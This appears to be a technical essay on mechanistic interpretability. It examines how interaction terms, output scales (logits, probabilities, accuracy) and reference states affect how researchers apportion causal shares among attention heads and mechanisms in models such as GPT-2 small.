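Switching off the three name movers has a larger effect. L10H7's removal effect changes from −1.25 to +0.27, so the head now helps the model choose the right name. If we plotted the logit difference with L10H7 on and off, once with the name movers on and once with them off, the two lines would cross, as in Lewontin's graph. The interaction term is −1.25 − 0.27 = −1.52, which is larger in magnitude than either removal effect.

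One plausible reason is that L10H7 responds to copying. McDougall and colleagues found in 2023 that these two heads suppress copying in GPT-2 small. With the name movers off, the model copies the right name much less, so L10H7 would lower that name's score less and may lower the wrong name's score more.

A single score for each head would hide these relations. The negative name movers and the heads that detect the repeated name both have positive interaction terms with the rest of the network as a whole, but their terms with the S-inhibition heads have opposite signs. For the negative name movers, the S-inhibition heads act more like a gate that makes them harmful.

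### Stored facts and statements in the prompt

The input can also change the balance between mechanisms. *Competition of Mechanisms* (Ortu, Jin and colleagues, 2024) studied what happens when a prompt contradicts something a model knows. It tested GPT-2 small on 10,000 prompts that first stated a falsehood, such as that Google developed the iPhone, and then repeated the sentence without its last word. The model could recall the stored fact and answer "Apple", or copy "Google" from the prompt. The study used only facts that the model completed correctly without the falsehood in the prompt.

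The model favoured the copied word over the true one on 96% of the prompts. This percentage only counts how often the copied word scored higher, so it doesn't measure how much copying contributed to any answer. Both words had high scores on average by the final layer.

The heads that most favoured the copied word included L9H9, a name mover in the IOI circuit, and L10H10, a backup name mover. The negative name movers, L10H7 and L11H10, opposed it most strongly. By direct logit attribution, these two heads made up about 70% of all the heads' contributions against the copied word. Switching off both reduced the proportion of true answers from 4.13% to 0.65%.

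The same two heads therefore hurt the model's performance on the IOI task but help it give true answers here. In both cases they lower the score of a word that other heads are copying. That word is the right answer on the IOI task but the wrong one when the prompt contains a falsehood.

Ortu and colleagues also found that these heads attend to the false word and lower its score, rather than raising the score of the true answer. The model gives the true answer if the false word's score falls far enough. When the researchers multiplied the heads' attention to the false word by five, the proportion of true answers rose from 4% to 50%. In Pythia-6.9B, a larger model, doing this to three heads raised the proportion from 30% to 50%. A true answer is therefore not good evidence that the recall mechanism was unusually strong on that prompt, because weaker copying can have the same result.

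The balance also depended on how similar the false word was in meaning to the true one. The researchers sorted the prompts into ten groups by this similarity. True answers were more common when the words were similar, and Pythia-6.9B gave them on nearly 45% of the prompts in the most similar group. A dataset with more pairs like Apple and Google would make stored knowledge look stronger than one with more pairs like Apple and Paris.

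Later studies support parts of this account but narrow its scope. Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, reproduced the main results on GPT-2 and Pythia-6.9B, but found that heads were much less specialised in Llama 3.1 8B. *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (2025) also reproduced the finding that changing the strength of certain heads shifts the balance, and examined whether those heads suppress false words in particular or copying in general. The distinction matters because a head that suppressed all copying would favour the stored fact only when the prompt was wrong.

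*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) reports that the more firmly a model has learned a fact in training, the less likely it is to follow a prompt that contradicts that fact. A Llama model followed the prompt 84.6% of the time for the least certain facts and 53.8% of the time for the most certain. The paper found the same trend in all five models it tested.

Given these two rates, how often the Llama model follows the prompt overall depends on the mix of facts in the test set as well as on the model. If 80% of the facts came from the least certain group and 20% from the most certain, the model would follow the prompt 78% of the time. With the proportions reversed, it would do so 60% of the time.

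In Ortu and colleagues' experiments, the two answers mostly compete through their scores near the end of the network. *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress* (2026) describes something closer to a true gate. It studies how models that accept both text and images handle conflicts between information in the prompt and what they have stored about an entity, such as a person or place. Without a conflict, MLP blocks at the entity's position promote the stored information. When the entity appears as text, early attention to the conflicting information largely switches these MLP blocks off, and the information in the prompt prevails. When the entity appears in an image, this suppression is not strong.

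The study tested this by blocking attention to the conflicting information. It separated the part of the effect that passed through the later MLP blocks from the part due to the attention heads alone. This loosely resembles freezing a backup to see whether it responds to a missing mechanism. For entities in text, blocking attention shifted the model strongly towards the stored answer. The share of stored knowledge in such a model would therefore depend on how many test questions used pictures.

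### Three ways to find an answer in a list

Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, give the most detailed account of how a mixture can vary with the input. They studied how models retrieve facts from lists in the prompt. Suppose a list says that Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and then asks what Tim loves. They found three mechanisms that can retrieve the answer:

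- The positional mechanism uses the fact that Tim is in the fourth pair, and retrieves the item from that pair.
- The lexical mechanism looks for the pair that contains "Tim".
- The reflexive mechanism uses a pointer to "tea" itself, which an earlier step has already found.

The reflexive mechanism is useful when the question is who loves tea. A transformer processes text from left to right, so the vector for "Tim" can't contain information about "tea", which comes later. The lexical mechanism therefore can't find "Tim" by searching for a name labeled "tea".

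All three mechanisms normally give the same answer, so the output doesn't show which of them is responsible. The researchers used patching to make them give different answers. They wrote a second prompt with the pairs rearranged and a question about Ann, who was now in the second pair and loved pie. They then copied the activation at the end of this prompt into the run on the original list, just before the model retrieves its answer. The positional mechanism should produce "jam", from the second pair of the original list. The lexical mechanism should produce "ale", which Ann loves in that list, and the reflexive mechanism should produce "pie".

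To check that the reflexive mechanism used a pointer, they repeated the experiment with an answer that was not in the original list. The model did not give that answer, as expected if the pointer had nothing to point to. When they patched one layer later, after the model had retrieved the answer, the model did give it.

With 20 groups in the list, the positional mechanism controlled the answer almost completely when it pointed to the first or last group, but accounted for only about 20% of the answers when it pointed to a group in the middle. Many of the remaining answers came from groups near the right position, which suggests that the model located the position only approximately. The general pattern held in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters.

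The relative importance of the other two mechanisms depended on which word the question asked for. In groups of three items, the model relied mainly on the reflexive mechanism when the answer came first in its group, mainly on the lexical mechanism when it came last, and on both when it was in the middle.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues summarised these results in a formula for the score of each group in the list. The positional mechanism adds a bell-shaped curve centred on the group it points to, and the curve is wider when that group is in the middle of the list. The lexical and reflexive mechanisms each add to the score of only the group they point to, by an amount set by that group's position. Once the positions are fixed, the formula is a sum of three separate contributions, much as the selector model is additive once s is fixed.

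They compared the formula's predicted probabilities with those of the 2-billion-parameter model gemma-2-2b-it, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. They also tried leaving out each mechanism:

| Mechanism left out of the formula | Answer first in its group | Answer in the middle | Answer last |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Positional | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Lexical | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
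| Reflexive | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.92 |

Leaving out the lexical mechanism lowers the score by 0.01 if the answer comes first and by 0.19 if it comes last. Leaving out the reflexive mechanism lowers it by 0.26 if the answer comes first and by 0.02 if it comes last. A researcher who tested only one kind of question would therefore conclude that one of these mechanisms hardly matters, and which one would depend on the question. Researchers had previously explained this behaviour as always choosing the group at the indicated position. A formula that does this scored an average of only 0.44, which is worse than the 0.50 from giving every group the same probability.

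The formula is a good approximation, but the contributions are not perfectly additive even with the positions fixed. When the lexical and positional mechanisms pointed to nearby groups, the lexical contribution grew and the positional one shrank. When the lexical and reflexive mechanisms pointed to nearby groups, the lexical contribution shrank. Fixing the input therefore removes the variation between inputs but doesn't guarantee that the contributions are additive for that input.

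How often a mechanism wins a conflict also doesn't measure how much it contributes to normal behaviour. For middle groups, the model gave the positional answer 20% of the time after the researchers made the mechanisms disagree. In an ordinary run the mechanisms agree, and two of them might be able to produce the answer without the third. So the 20% doesn't measure the effect of removing the positional mechanism or its share of the correct answer's score.

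The length of the text also changes the mixture. The researchers inserted filler sentences between the groups, which made little difference at first. As they added more, up to about 10,000 tokens, the lexical mechanism became weaker, while the positional mechanism and answers near the right position became slightly more common. The positional information also became less precise, especially for groups in the first half of the list. The researchers suggest this may help explain why language models often miss information in the middle of long texts.

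## How the output scale creates or removes interactions

Most of the interaction terms given so far are for the logit difference. If a researcher records probabilities instead in the same four runs, the term can change size, vanish or change sign. Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011), in *On the interpretation of removable interactions*, illustrate this with a 100 km drive. Driving at 50 km/h instead of 40 saves 30 minutes, but driving at 70 instead of 60 saves only about 14. Whether the two increases are equal depends on whether they are measured in kilometres per hour or in minutes saved, and both units are valid.

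### Two mechanisms that each add 3 logits

Suppose that a model chooses between two answers, and that A and B each add 3 to the logit difference, L, whatever the other is doing. The probability of the right answer is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−L)).

The graph of p against L is S-shaped, steep around 50% and nearly flat close to 0% and 100%. The effect of the two mechanisms on the probability therefore depends on where L starts:

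| L with both off | p, neither on | p, one on | p, both on | I in logits | I in probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.018 | 0.269 | 0.881 | 0 | +0.36 |
| −3 | 0.047 | 0.500 | 0.953 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.953 | 0.998 | 0 | −0.41 |

Starting from −4, the first mechanism moves the model mostly along the flat bottom of the curve and the second moves it up the steep part, so the pair looks AND-like. Starting from 0, the first mechanism produces most of the possible increase in probability and leaves little for the second to add, so the pair looks OR-like. Starting from −3, the probabilities are symmetric around 50% and the interaction is zero on both scales.

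For small effects, we can separate the network's contribution from the curve's. If A and B have added effects of a and b in logits, and their interaction in logits is I_L, then the interaction in probability is roughly

p(1 − p) × [I_L + (1 − 2p) × a × b],

where p is the probability with both mechanisms off. The second term in the brackets comes entirely from the bend in the curve. If both mechanisms help, it is positive below 50% and negative above. This fits the result of Vaidvanathan and colleagues that interaction depends on curvature, because their result concerns the whole path from the residual stream to the recorded number. A bend in the metric counts as much as a bend in the network.

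Other common scales produce still more relations from the −4 case. One is accuracy, which here is 1 if the right answer has the higher score and 0 otherwise.

| Scale | Neither | One | Both | I | Each share if first | Each share if second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | −4 | −1 | 2 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| Probability | 0.018 | 0.269 | 0.881 | +0.36 | 29% | 71% |
| Natural log of probability | −4.02 | −1.31 | −0.13 | −1.52 | 70% | 30% |
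| Accuracy | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 | 0% | 100% |

The same two mechanisms are additive, AND-like, OR-like or a pure AND, depending on which output measure the researcher uses. If L had started at −2, they would have been a pure OR instead of a pure AND when measured by accuracy, since either mechanism alone would have raised L above zero.

### Independent alternatives and multiplied factors

Like logits, a log scale for the failure rate can remove an interaction. Suppose the model always fails with mechanisms A and B both off, succeeds 90% of the time with either one on alone, and fails with both on only when both mechanisms fail. If they fail independently, the failure rate with both on is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. The success rates with neither, A, B and both on are then 0, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.99, so the interaction is −0.81. Each mechanism accounts for 91% of the effect if it is turned on first and 9% if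 it is turned on second. But each mechanism divides the failure rate by 10 in either order. On the scale −log₁₀(1 − p), where p is the success rate, the four outputs are 0, 1, 1 and 2, so the interaction is zero and each mechanism accounts for 50% of the effect.

Now suppose the output is a product of two factors, each of which is 1 when its mechanism is on and 0.1 when it is off. The outputs are 0.01, 0.1, 0.1 and 1, the interaction is +0.81, and the shares are 9% for the mechanism turned on first and 91% for the one turned on second. Taking log₁₀ turns the outputs into −2, −1, −1 and 0, which are additive again.

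Rothman and Greenland's hypothetical cancer rates of 1, 3, 4 and 12 also follow this pattern. Because 3 × 4 = 12, smoking and drinking are exactly additive in the logarithm of the rate, and on that scale smoking accounts for 56% of the effect and drinking for 44%. But a health service that wants to know how many cases it could prevent has to count cases, and 6 of the 11 extra cases are still due to interaction.

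The logarithm in the first example is undefined if either alternative always succeeds, because 1 − p is then zero. The logarithm in the second example is undefined if the factors are 0 when off. These limits are the pure OR and pure AND tables, respectively.

### Interactions that no rescaling removes

Psychologists have worried about this problem for decades because they rarely observe the quantity they care about. Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, imagined a memory experiment in which recall falls more between 5 and 20 seconds in one condition than in another. Whether people forget faster in the first condition depends on how the probability of recall relates to the quality of the stored information. Loftus drew four possible relations, all increasing. Two preserved the interaction, one removed it and one reversed it.

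An interaction is removable if some strictly increasing rescaling of the output makes the interaction zero. Such a rescaling can stretch or shrink the gaps between outputs, but it can't reorder them or make different outputs equal.

The pure AND and pure OR tables are not removable. Let f be any strictly increasing function, so that f(1) > f(0). In the pure AND table only Y11 is 1, so the interaction on the new scale is

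f(1) − f(0) − f(0) + f(0) = f(1) − f(0),

which is positive. In the pure OR table only Y00 is 0, so the interaction is

f(1) − f(1) − f(1) + f(0) = f(0) − f(1),

which is negative. Neither can be zero.

A strictly increasing rescaling f also cannot remove an interaction in which an effect changes sign. Suppose A raises the output when B is on and lowers it when B is off, so Y11 > Y01 and Y10 < Y00. Because f preserves both inequalities, A's removal effect stays positive and its added effect stays negative. The interaction is the removal effect minus the added effect, so it must be positive. If A instead lowers the output when B is on and raises it when B is off, the interaction must be negative.

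If neither mechanism's effect is ever zero or changes sign, a suitable f always exists. In the first table, for example, the outputs are 10, 2, 4 and 0, and changing the 10 to 6 removes the interaction while keeping the outputs in the same order.

A non-zero interaction I is removable exactly when it is smaller, ignoring signs, than both the sum of A's added and removal effects and the same sum for B. In the first table the sums are 8 and 12 and I is 4, so the interaction is removable. In the pure AND table all three are 1, so it isn't. *Buy three but get only two* (Garcia-Marques, Garcia-Marques and Brauer, 2014) makes the related claim that the smallest effect in a two-by-two table is always uninterpretable.

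### Why removing an interaction does not settle the shares

Many scales can remove a removable interaction, and they can give the mechanisms different percentages. In the first table, replacing 0, 2, 4 and 10 with 0, 2, 4 and 6 makes the effects additive and gives A 33% of the total. Replacing them with 0, 1, 9 and 10 also keeps the order and makes the effects additive, but gives A 10%. A's share could be anything between 0% and 50%. Only the ranking is fixed, because B alone produces more than A alone on every increasing scale.

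Finer measurements narrow the choice. The theory of additive conjoint measurement, which Duncan Luce and John Tukey introduced in 1964, concerns when the order of the outputs alone is enough to support an additive scale. With three or more settings of each factor, the order has to satisfy extra conditions. Loftus gives an example that fails one of them, shown here as if A and B were mechanisms that a researcher could set to off, half strength or full strength:

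| | B off | B half | B full |
|---|---|---|---|
| A off | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| A half | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| A full | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.90 |

Turning up either mechanism always raises the output, and the four corners on their own have a removable interaction of −0.05, but no output scale makes the whole table additive. On an additive scale, each output would be an amount for A's setting plus an amount for B's. A full plus B half would exceed A half plus B full, because 0.70 is more than 0.65, and A half plus B off would exceed A off plus B half, because 0.45 is more than 0.35. Adding these inequalities and cancelling the terms that appear on both sides leaves A full plus B off exceeding A off plus B full. But the table has 0.50 for the first and 0.55 for the second, which violates a condition for additivity called double cancellation. A table that uses only on and off can therefore make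 an interaction look removable when intermediate settings would show that it isn't.

### Applying the test to measured effects

The pure tables depend on exact equalities, which are hard to establish from data. Wagenmakers and colleagues call such cases "borderline nonremovable", because replacing a zero effect with an arbitrarily small one can make them removable. They warn that researchers often find apparent equalities when a condition is so easy or so hard that performance can't change. Of the 66 significant two-by-two interactions they found in a year of the journal *Psychology and Aging*, only four were clearly nonremovable. *The monotonic linear model* (2024) provides a statistical test for removable interactions.

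The heads that detect the repeated name in the IOI circuit are borderline in this sense. L4H11 had an added effect of 0.001 and a removal effect of 0.451. If the 0.001 is not just noise, a rescaling might remove the interaction, but it would have to stretch one gap about 450 times as much as another. The existence of such an extreme scale is a poor reason to call these effects additive.

Accuracy can show an interaction even when the underlying logits are additive. In the example that starts from −4, accuracy gives a pure AND, which no strictly increasing rescaling can remove. This happens because accuracy merges all the logit differences below zero into one value. The proof therefore shows only that nobody can recover additivity from the accuracies.

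Sign reversals are better evidence of an interaction that doesn't depend on the scale. On the IOI task, for example, the negative name mover L10H7 becomes helpful when the name movers are switched off, and the heads outside the circuit become harmful when the circuit is switched off. These results are averages, but the heads outside the circuit were also harmful without it on most individual prompt pairs. Vaidvanathan and colleagues report that switching off every head did less damage than switching off only the circuit on 860 of the 1,000 pairs.

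The individual results matter because the proof about sign reversals applies to one prompt at a time. Changing the scale before averaging can reverse the sign of an average effect. For example, suppose a mechanism raises L from 5 to 9 on one prompt and lowers it from 0.5 to −0.5 on another. The average logit difference rises by 1.5, but the average probability falls by 12 percentage points because the probability on the first prompt was already near 100%.

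### Is one scale the right one?

The main argument for logits is that they closely match how a transformer works. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that a component can easily add a fixed amount to the logit difference, because it adds a vector to the residual stream and the logits are read off the stream almost linearly. It can't easily add a fixed amount to a probability, they note, because adding 2 to a logit can raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting point. If a head always lowers a repeated name's logit by 1, it seems odd to say that its contribution has changed because another head has changed the starting point.

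The final normalisation can create an interaction between mechanisms that simply add to the stream, because it divides the stream by its overall size. As a simplified example, suppose the stream has two coordinates, (0, 4), and A and B each add 3 to the first. The logit difference is 10 times the first coordinate divided by the length of the vector. With neither mechanism on, it is 0. With one on, the vector is (3, 4), which has length 5, and the logit difference is 6. With both on, the vector is (6, 4) and the logit difference is about 8.3. The separate effects sum to 12, so normalisation alone has produced an interaction of about −3.7. The problem should be smaller in a real model, where a single head usually contributes a small part of the stream.

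A more serious limitation is that a nearly linear readout doesn't make the earlier layers linear. The large interactions in the IOI circuit, such as the one involving the name mover L9H9, are all measured in the logit difference, which is supposed to be the best scale for transformers.

*reward-lens* (2026), a software library, deals with reward models, which have a simpler readout. A reward model gives an answer a single score instead of predicting the next word. This score is a linear function of the final hidden state, so it is an obvious scale for the model's output. But developers often use the same S-shaped curve to convert the difference between two scores into the probability that a person prefers one answer, and then there is again a choice of scale, between scores and probabilities.

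The argument for probability is that it is often what people care about. If removing a mechanism lowers the rate of right answers from 88% to 27%, a user sees 61 more failures per hundred questions, and knowing that the mechanism contributes 3 logits doesn't help them. If the model always gives its highest-scoring answer, accuracy is closer than probability to what the user experiences. So the AND-like pattern is a real fact about the model's reliability, even if nothing inside the model resembles an AND gate.

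The right scale depends on the claim. Logits are the better default for claims about what components do inside the network, because the S-shaped curve that converts logits to probabilities can create interactions that have nothing to do with how the components affect each other. Probability or accuracy is better for claims about failures or risk. It would be a mistake to describe a share measured in logits as a share of the model's correct answers.

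An interaction isn't necessarily an artefact just because changing the output scale removes it. In the runs by Gong and colleagues, the four combinations of keeping or removing the name movers and their backups gave average logit differences of 2.57, 2.27, 2.29 and 1.27. On the scale e^(2.2L), where L is the logit difference, the two groups' effects are additive to within rounding, and the groups get 49% and 51% of the total. But the only reason to use that scale is that it makes the effects additive. The backups also responded to the loss of the name movers, whichever scale is used.

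### Which metrics researchers use

The standard advice is to use the logit difference. Zhang and Nanda recommend it over probability, partly because probability can hide components that hurt performance. In one of their IOI experiments, the right name had a probability of only 0.03 in the corrupted run, so restoring a harmful head could lower it by at most 0.03. They counted a head as detected if its effect was two standard deviations from the mean, so a negative effect had to be below −0.027. The negative name mover L11H10 scored −0.022, so they missed it. When they replaced the names with three unrelated ones, the probability started at 0.0005 and they missed both negative name movers, although they still detected both using the logit difference.

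The choice of metric also changed where effects appeared. On factual recall in GPT-2 XL, Zhang and Nanda found that the total effect of MLP blocks at the last subject token was 4.33 times their effect at the middle subject tokens when measured in probability, but 1.22 times when measured in logit difference. Someone who saw only the probability ratio would think that the last token was overwhelmingly important.

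Heimersheim and Nanda also trust the logit difference most, but advise researchers to compute several metrics, partly because a patch can raise the logit difference just by damaging the model. The corrupted run usually favours the wrong answer, so anything that makes the model less confident will lower that answer's score and look like a recovery. They therefore recommend checking the two answers separately. They also think accuracy is reasonable for confirming that a proposed circuit works, but not for measuring the partial contributions of its components.

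Work from 2025 and 2026 mostly follows this advice. *Test, then Route* (2026) reports both how far a patch moves the logit difference and how often it flips the answer. It counts a flip only if the two possible answers keep at least 30% of the total probability, which guards against counting patches that break the model. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) reports the log-probability of each answer as well as the logit difference.

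When a task has more than two possible answers, researchers have to decide what to compare the correct one with. *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025) uses the average score of all four options and also checks whether the correct one scores highest. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) uses ten confidence levels and compares the one the model originally chose with the average of the other nine. An average can hide which alternative a mechanism affects, so the choice of comparison is also part of the scale.

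Some studies use different scales for different purposes. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) examines how an irrelevant number in a prompt shifts a model's estimate towards that number. It uses probabilities to measure the size of this shift and a logit difference to find the components responsible. This is sensible, but it means that a component's share of the logit difference is not its share of the shift.

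Different metrics can also agree on which components matter. *Weight Patching* (2026) compared a measure based on the model's internal vectors with Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures the change in the whole output distribution. On one task in Llama 3.1 8B, the two produced nearly identical maps of the important heads and neurons. This is good evidence about where the important components are, but percentages also depend on the sizes of the effects, and two maps can highlight the same heads with quite different shares.

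## How the reference state changes the shares

To compute a share, a researcher must choose a reference state as well as an output scale. Only Y11 is independent of this choice, because each of the other three runs has at least one mechanism in its reference state. Changing the reference can therefore change those three runs, every effect, and the total that the shares divide. A share depends on which alternative the researcher chose to compare with the actual run.

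### Definite effects without definite shares

Northcott builds this choice into his definition of causal efficacy. The efficacy of a cause C for an outcome E is

E(C & W₁) − E(C₀ & W₀),

where C₀ is the alternative to C, and W₁ and W₀ are the background conditions, including the other causes. The background should stay the same in both terms, apart from any changes that result from replacing C with C₀. Striking a match has an effect only if there is oxygen in the air, so the background matters. The alternative matters too, since kicking a ball rather than throwing it makes a different difference from kicking it rather than leaving it alone.

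For a mechanism A, C is its normal activation, C₀ is its reference state, and the background includes the prompt and the state of B. A's added effect and removal effect are both efficacies in this sense. They use the same reference state but different backgrounds.

Sober concluded from cases like the particle and Jane's height that different sciences mean different things by apportioning causal responsibility. But Northcott thinks that one formula covers all these cases, and that the answers seem to conflict only because they compare the cause with different alternatives. For example, Earth's gravity has a smaller efficacy when compared with the Moon's gravity than when compared with no gravity.

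Northcott applies the formula to a corn plant that is 145 cm tall. Without genes there would be no plant, so the efficacy of its genes is 145 cm. In an environment where nothing grows, such as interstellar space, its height would also be zero, so the efficacy of its environment is 145 cm too. Northcott considers the objection that each should get only half the height. He replies that genes and environment together also have an efficacy of 145 cm, so no efficacy exceeds the plant's height and there is no paradox.

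He is right that there is no paradox, but his reply doesn't divide the 145 cm. It gives three definite effects, two separate and one joint, and the separate effects sum to twice the joint one, as in the pure AND table. Specifying the alternative hasn't removed the interaction.

A different alternative can remove it. The plant comes from the tallest of three strains and received the best of three fertilisers. In Northcott's table of heights, strain and fertiliser are exactly additive, so comparing the plant with other plants in the table gives definite shares:

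| Alternative | Total effect | Interaction | Share of genes | Share of environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No genes, no environment for growth | 145 cm | 145 cm | 0% or 100% | 0% or 100% |
| Shortest strain, worst fertiliser | 70 cm | 0 | 14% | 86% |
| Shortest strain, middle fertiliser | 40 cm | 0 | 25% | 75% |
| Middle strain, worst fertiliser | 65 cm | 0 | 8% | 92% |

The plant is the same in every row. Choosing the alternative determines the shares in the last three rows, where they differ from row to row, but not in the first row.

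Using an ordinary alternative as the reference state doesn't guarantee that separate effects add up to the combined effect either. For Northcott's farmer, new plants or a new greenhouse would each raise the yield, but both together would lower it. All three effects are definite, yet the first two don't determine how to divide the third between the plants and the greenhouse. Northcott's formula measures how much difference a cause made in stated circumstances, as he intended, but dividing a total among interacting causes requires a further rule.

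### Interaction as curvature

The corn table suggests that interactions may be smaller when the alternative is closer to the actual case. Vaidyanathan and colleagues proved a version of this for a transformer component and its bypass, which both add to the residual stream. Everything after that point, including the output scale, is a function f of the stream.

Suppose first that the stream is a single number. Let z be its value on the reference prompt. Moving to the normal prompt changes the component's contribution by m and the bypass's contribution by b. The four runs are then

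Y00 = f(z), Y10 = f(z + m), Y01 = f(z + b), Y11 = f(z + m + b).

The interaction follows in four steps:

1. The component's added effect is f(z + m) − f(z). This is the slope of f, added up over a stretch of length m that starts at z.
2. Its removal effect is f(z + m + b) − f(z + b). This is the slope added up over a stretch of the same length that starts at z + b.
3. The interaction is the second minus the first. It therefore adds up, over a stretch of length m, how much the slope changes when the stream moves by b.
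4. The slope changes over a distance b by b times the average curvature, where curvature means the second derivative of f, or how fast its slope changes.

So

I = m × b × average curvature.

For example, if f(z) = z², the curvature is 2 everywhere and I = 2mb. With z, m and b all equal to 1, the outputs are 1, 4, 4 and 9, and the interaction is 9 − 4 − 4 + 1 = 2, which equals 2mb.

In a real transformer, the stream is a vector, so m and b are vectors too. The curvature is a matrix of second derivatives, H, averaged over the parallelogram with the four runs at its corners, and the interaction is mᵀHb. Its size is at most the length of m times the length of b times the largest curvature in the parallelogram. The proof requires f to be smooth, which the paper shows is true of the usual parts of a transformer, such as softmax, normalisation and common activation functions.

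If f is affine, meaning a linear function plus a constant, its curvature is zero and there is no interaction at any distance. If f is curved, the interaction can still be small because m and b are small. The function z² shows what happens to the shares as the reference approaches the normal run, starting from z = 1 with m = b:

| m and b | Total effect | Interaction | Component's share if first | Component's share if second |
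|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 2 | 37.5% | 62.5% |
| 0.1 | 0.44 | 0.02 | 47.7% | 52.3% |
| 0.01 | 0.0404 | 0.0002 | 49.8% | 50.2% |

The total effect shrinks roughly in proportion to the distance, while the interaction shrinks with the square of the distance. The shares therefore become almost additive, even though f is equally curved in every row.

There are exceptions. If z is 0 instead of 1, the slope at the reference is zero, and the interaction is half of the total effect at every distance. A product of two signals that are both zero in the reference state is a pure AND, no matter how weak the signals are.

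Both the component and its bypass also have to be close to their reference values. Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested the formula on six heads in the IOI circuit by gradually moving each head's patched activation from its normal value to its value on the reference prompt. The interaction grew roughly in proportion to the distance, as the formula predicts when m grows and b stays fixed. But the head's effects also grow roughly in proportion to m, so moving only the head closer to its reference would not make its two effects agree.

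### Close and distant prompts

To see how much this matters in practice, the same study compared how removal effects and added effects rank the attention heads. A rank correlation of 1 means that both put the heads in the same order, and 0 means that the two orders are unrelated. For GPT-2 small, the correlations were:

| Task | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Subject-verb agreement | 0.996 |
| IOI, reference prompt with the names swapped | 0.919 |
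| Gender bias | 0.603 |
| Choosing a later year | 0.513 |
| IOI, reference prompt with three unrelated names | 0.509 |

For subject-verb agreement, the reference prompt switches one word between singular and plural, and the choice of effect barely changes the ranking. At the other end of the table, the two rankings agree only moderately. In larger models, the correlation between them fell as low as 0.15 for IOI (in GPT-2 medium) and 0.10 for choosing a later year (in GPT-2 XL).

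The two IOI rows are the best evidence because they use the same model, task and heads and differ only in the reference prompt. Comparisons between tasks are harder to interpret. Vaidyanathan and colleagues attribute the low correlation on the task of choosing a later year to a reference prompt that differs more from the normal one, although in their case study of this task it changes only the last two digits of the starting year, to 01. The number of altered words is therefore a poor guide to how much the network's activations change. The later layers may also be more curved on some tasks than on others.

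Rank correlation is also an imperfect measure of additivity. If every removal effect were twice the added effect, the correlation would be 1 even though every head had an interaction. Conversely, many heads have effects close to zero, so tiny differences can reorder them and lower the correlation even when interactions are small. This may be why the gender bias result is lower than one might expect from earlier work. In 2020, Vig and colleagues found that the two effects of each head were approximately equal on a gender bias dataset, and they assumed no interaction. Vaidyanathan and colleagues attribute that finding to the small change in the prompt, which only swapped "she" for "he".

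A reference prompt that closely resembles the original can hide a mechanism completely. If every "Mary" becomes "John" and vice versa, the repeated name stays in the same position, so a head that signals this position writes nearly the same output on both prompts. Replacing one output with the other then changes little, and the head appears to have no effect and no interaction. With this reference prompt, ranking heads by removal effect would leave all four induction heads out of the top 26. One of them, L5H5, ranks second of all 144 heads when the reference prompt has three unrelated names.

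*Explaining the Explainer* (2026) describes a related problem in transformers that find formulas to fit data. Replacing every component's activation with its value from another prompt should have stopped the model from producing the formula's original operator, but when the two prompts were similar, the model still did well on every operator tested. Y00 is then nearly as high as Y11, so there is little total effect to divide and any shares of it are unstable.

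Of the 129 compiled Tracr programs, 99 had essentially no interactions. The reason is that each operation reads only the variables it needs, not distance. A component can therefore interact with its bypass only if a later operation uses both the component's output and something else that the prompt changes, for example to compare two counts. Even in the other 30 programs, the interaction was zero in nearly half of the cases where patching a component changed the output.

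This makes Tracr an easy benchmark for circuit-finding methods. If the added and removal effects are equal, a method loses no information by measuring only one of them. In the IOI circuit, the same method could miss most of the heads that detect the repeated name, or rank the name mover L9H9 twelfth, depending on which effect it measured.

### Another prompt or zero

The reference state can change the shares even when there is no interaction. Patching from another prompt measures how much a mechanism's output differs between two prompts, while zero ablation measures how much it contributes on one. Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, proves that neither quantity limits the size of the other in a model whose components simply add to the output. Suppose that A and B contribute these amounts to the logit difference:

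| | Normal prompt | Reference prompt | Loss from patching | Loss from zeroing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| B | 2 | −2 | 4 | 2 |

A accounts for 20% of the total effect if the reference is the other prompt and 71% if it is zero. Both figures are exact, and neither depends on the order of testing. A contributes a lot on both prompts, but most of the difference between the prompts comes from B.

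Khemais also shows that mechanisms in an additive model can look redundant. Suppose a positive score means "Mary" and a negative score means "John", and two mechanisms each contribute −1 on a John prompt and +2 on a Mary prompt. The score on the John prompt is then −2. Patching in either mechanism's output from the Mary prompt raises the score to +1 and flips the answer, while zeroing either one leaves the score at −1. A researcher might conclude that either mechanism is sufficient and neither is necessary, as if each were a backup for the other, although neither responds to the other.

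Khemais (2026), in *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation*, then compared the two interventions in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. The test used five versions of the IOI task with different names. For each version, a search over all 336 attention heads and 28 MLP blocks selected six that together restored the right answer when patched into a run on the reference prompt. Khemais then set the same six to zero on the normal prompt and compared the sizes of the two effects:

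| Names | Recovery from patching | Gap between patching and ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Mary and John | 1.000 | 0.678 |
| Alice and Bob | 0.963 | 0.489 |
| Sarah and Tom | 0.999 | 0.546 |
| Anna and Mike | 1.000 | 0.852 |
| Lucy and Sam | 0.673 | 0.224 |

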